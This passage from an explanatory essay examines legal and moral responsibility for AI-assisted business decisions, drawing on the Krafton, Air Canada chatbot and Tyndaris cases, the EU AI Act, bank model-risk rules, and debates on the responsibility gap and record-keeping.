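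The sellers sued Krafton over the contract, and nobody accused Kim of breaching his duties as a director, so the case does not decide whether the business judgment rule covers advice from a chatbot. It does show that a chatbot's involvement changes little when a manager has full control. A colleague correctly warned Kim, ChatGPT gave him a similar warning, and he chose to go ahead. The company was held responsible for his choice, just as it would have been if a consultant had written the plan.

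### Air Canada and the chatbot's promise

A company also answers to outsiders for what its systems tell them. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later told him the airline did not allow this. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Rivers (2024) rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

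According to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*, Rivers held that Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He awarded $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares. The airline had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could not avoid liability by blaming it.

This is a minor case to rely on heavily. Steve Hedley calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in an email discussion among legal scholars (Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the ruling does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. That hardly matters for the principle, because the tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page.

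Companies can expect the same treatment when an AI agent makes a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all American states have adopted, allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person was aware of it. If the food group's agent orders two ovens instead of one, the group usually owes the supplier for both. A spending limit set only in the group's own mandate may not help, because the supplier cannot know about it.

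### Tyndaris and what the system was for

The food group might try to recover its $35 million loss from the company that supplied the forecast, but its success would depend mostly on their contract. Software suppliers commonly exclude any promise about business results and limit their liability to about a year of fees. If the group pays $500,000 a year and the contract limits liability to one year of fees, it could recover at most about 1.4 percent of its loss, unless it could prove fraud or something similar.

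European product law would not fill this gap. A revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software they put on the market after 9 December 2026, even without proof of fault. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and damaged property, and a company cannot use it to recover the cost of a bad acquisition. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

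A buyer can still argue that the seller exaggerated what the system could do. This was at issue between the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan and Tyndaris, an investment firm that traded for him using a system called K1. The account lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018, after a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once a price falls to a set level. FA Magazine's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that Li's company sued Tyndaris and that Tyndaris sued for $3 million in unpaid fees. Tyndaris denied that its founder, Raffaele Costa, had overstated K1's abilities, and said he had never guaranteed a profit.

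Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, gave a different reason not to blame the system. He told FA Magazine that K1 was never designed to decide on stop-losses. It produced one signal of market mood that Tyndaris could use to open a position and another for changing or closing one. If he was right, people or other software chose the order that lost the money, even though the strategy was sold as AI.

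There appears to be no published ruling on who was to blame. The parties disagreed about which decisions K1 would make and which Tyndaris would make, a division they could have written down in advance. Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for a German firm, told FA Magazine that investors like him could not judge the code. Clients who cannot judge the code have more reason to ask for a written division of decisions and for the system's results on earlier trades.

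### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, promoting and dismissing workers, judging whether individuals can repay a loan, pricing their life and health insurance, and operating critical infrastructure. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices.

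The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary portfolio choices. Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, note that the list leaves out many business uses because the Act aims to protect the rights of individuals. Recommending a $60 million acquisition therefore does not make a system high-risk, but ranking applicants for a job in one of the cafés does. If the food group uses AI after the purchase to choose which bakery managers to dismiss, that part of the work falls under the Act.

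Likewise, the EU's data protection law generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on an individual. Because the rule protects individuals, a corporate division that loses its budget cannot invoke it, though a café owner seeking a personal loan can.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

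Mozzarelli and Schneider find this inadequate for strategic decisions because the Act treats AI as a product whose output a person inspects for danger, and largely leaves out how people and the system reach a decision together. The overseer also depends on controls that the manufacturer designed. A stop button would not help much in the bakery deal, because the problem was that nobody asked a particular question about the leases. They add that nobody can fully specify the circumstances of choices such as mergers beforehand, and that checking everything would overload the human controller. They would prefer the law to cover the whole process, including the design of the tools and the skills of the people who use them. They offer no data on whether this would lead to better acquisitions.

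Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Companies were due to start complying with the duties for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, the National Law Review reported that month. The law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### What regulators expect of banks

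Banks have the most developed rules for the kind of error that led to the bakery purchase. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and another banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published joint guidance on "model risk", the harm that can result from acting on a wrong model or using a model for the wrong purpose. Its central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by people who understand the model, have no stake in its success, and have enough influence to get it changed.

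The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set out similar expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. These banks should keep an inventory of their models and rank them by importance and complexity. People independent of the developers should validate the models, and the bank should be ready to restrict or adjust any that perform badly. A named senior manager should take overall responsibility.

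None of this binds a food company, but it could borrow most of the method. The food group would place the acquisition system in its top risk tier and have a validator other than the supplier or the head of acquisitions test it. If the group had bought only three companies before, the validator could not establish how accurate the forecasts were. But asking which data the system used for rent would still have exposed the problem with the leases. Such a review mainly takes the time of someone skilled enough to ask these questions, so a company might reasonably limit it to systems that influence large sums or many small ones.

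### Is there a responsibility gap?

Legal liability does not settle who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody does. He says we hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it works and can control what it does. But a learning system changes its own rules with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

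In the bakery case, the argument would be that the supplier and the directors each contributed to the loss, but none of them controlled the step that went wrong. On this view, the supplier could not know what the program it built would later recommend, because the program kept learning from the food group's own data, and the directors could not see how it worked.

Deborah Johnson replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap depends on human choices and does not follow from the technology. People decide whether to release a system they do not fully understand, and they can decide beforehand who will answer for it. A dog's owner cannot predict each bite but can keep the dog on a lead. The food group's directors knew that the system could be wrong in ways they could not foresee. They could have limited the size of the purchase or commissioned an ordinary review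 of the leases, and by the same reasoning they are responsible for doing neither.

This reply works well for most commercial choices, although it changes what people are responsible for. The directors are to blame for taking a careless risk rather than for the particular error. If they took every sensible precaution and the system still failed, they might deserve no blame. Ordinary business failures often end this way too, and the shareholders bear the loss because they accepted the risk in return for profits. This outcome is harder to accept for a baker who loses her job, because she never agreed to the risk, and being told that nobody was at fault gives her neither compensation nor an explanation.

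The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that human operators get too much of the blame when automated systems fail. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the nearest operator to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system's reputation.

The first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car is a plausible example. In 2019 American prosecutors decided that Uber, which was testing the car, was not criminally liable. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The police had found that she was probably watching a television programme on her phone, so she was not blameless. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that drove itself almost all the time, and people find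 it hard to stay attentive during such a task.

In the food group, the person most likely to be blamed is an analyst who had to approve hundreds of the system's outputs, with less than a minute for each. He looks responsible because his name is on the approval. A fair inquiry would examine what he could have found out in that time and whether he had the authority to refuse. It would also establish who decided that one analyst was enough, since that person had far more control over the outcome.

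### The records each answer needs

An inquiry two years after the purchase can answer such questions only from records, and each party's responsibility turns on different ones:

| Question about the bakery purchase | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the directors inform themselves? | The board papers, the questions they asked, their approvals, and any objections |
| Did the head of acquisitions act within her authority? | The mandate in force that day and the name of whoever set or changed its limits |
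| Did the system fail, or did its users give it bad data? | The model version, the inputs, and the original output |
| Did the supplier promise more than it delivered? | The contract, the sales material and the test results |
| Did the analyst have a real chance to object? | The number of cases he handled, the time he had for each, his overrides, and what happened to them |

The exact model version matters because suppliers update their systems. If the supplier has changed the program four times since the purchase, running it again is weak evidence of what advice the board received. A language model may also answer the same question differently the next time, so the company has to save the original output as well as the inputs. Records of overrides matter in disputes like Zillow's, where outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss came from the algorithm and how much from the managers.

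A company can also lose a case because it fails to produce records. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its contract with Moffatt, but this defence failed because the airline did not produce the relevant terms, according to the ruling quoted in Daly.

Managers may prefer to keep no records, because records can prove the case against them. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The deletion did not protect Krafton, because his messages to colleagues survived, including one in which he shared the chatbot's plan. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026) observes that the chatbot sessions strengthened the evidence that the company's real motive was financial. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that what executives type into AI tools may not be confidential in the way legal advice is, and that the other side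 in a lawsuit may be able to obtain it.

Montagnani and Passador propose that boards keep records of their deliberations and of their disagreements with a system's recommendations, and set procedures for handling strange outputs. A written disagreement is useful even when the board turns out to be wrong, because it shows that somebody considered the matter. If reviewers have to write a reason every time, however, they will soon copy the same sentence. The company could require a few lines in the reviewer's own words for acquisitions and only a reason code for small orders.

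Records of acquisition decisions also need to be kept much longer than records of routine decisions. The EU AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which might be enough for a dispute over a job application. But the food group discovered its loss after two years, and an English court will generally hear a contract claim brought within six years of the breach. A company in the group's position that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the original forecast 18 months before discovering the loss.
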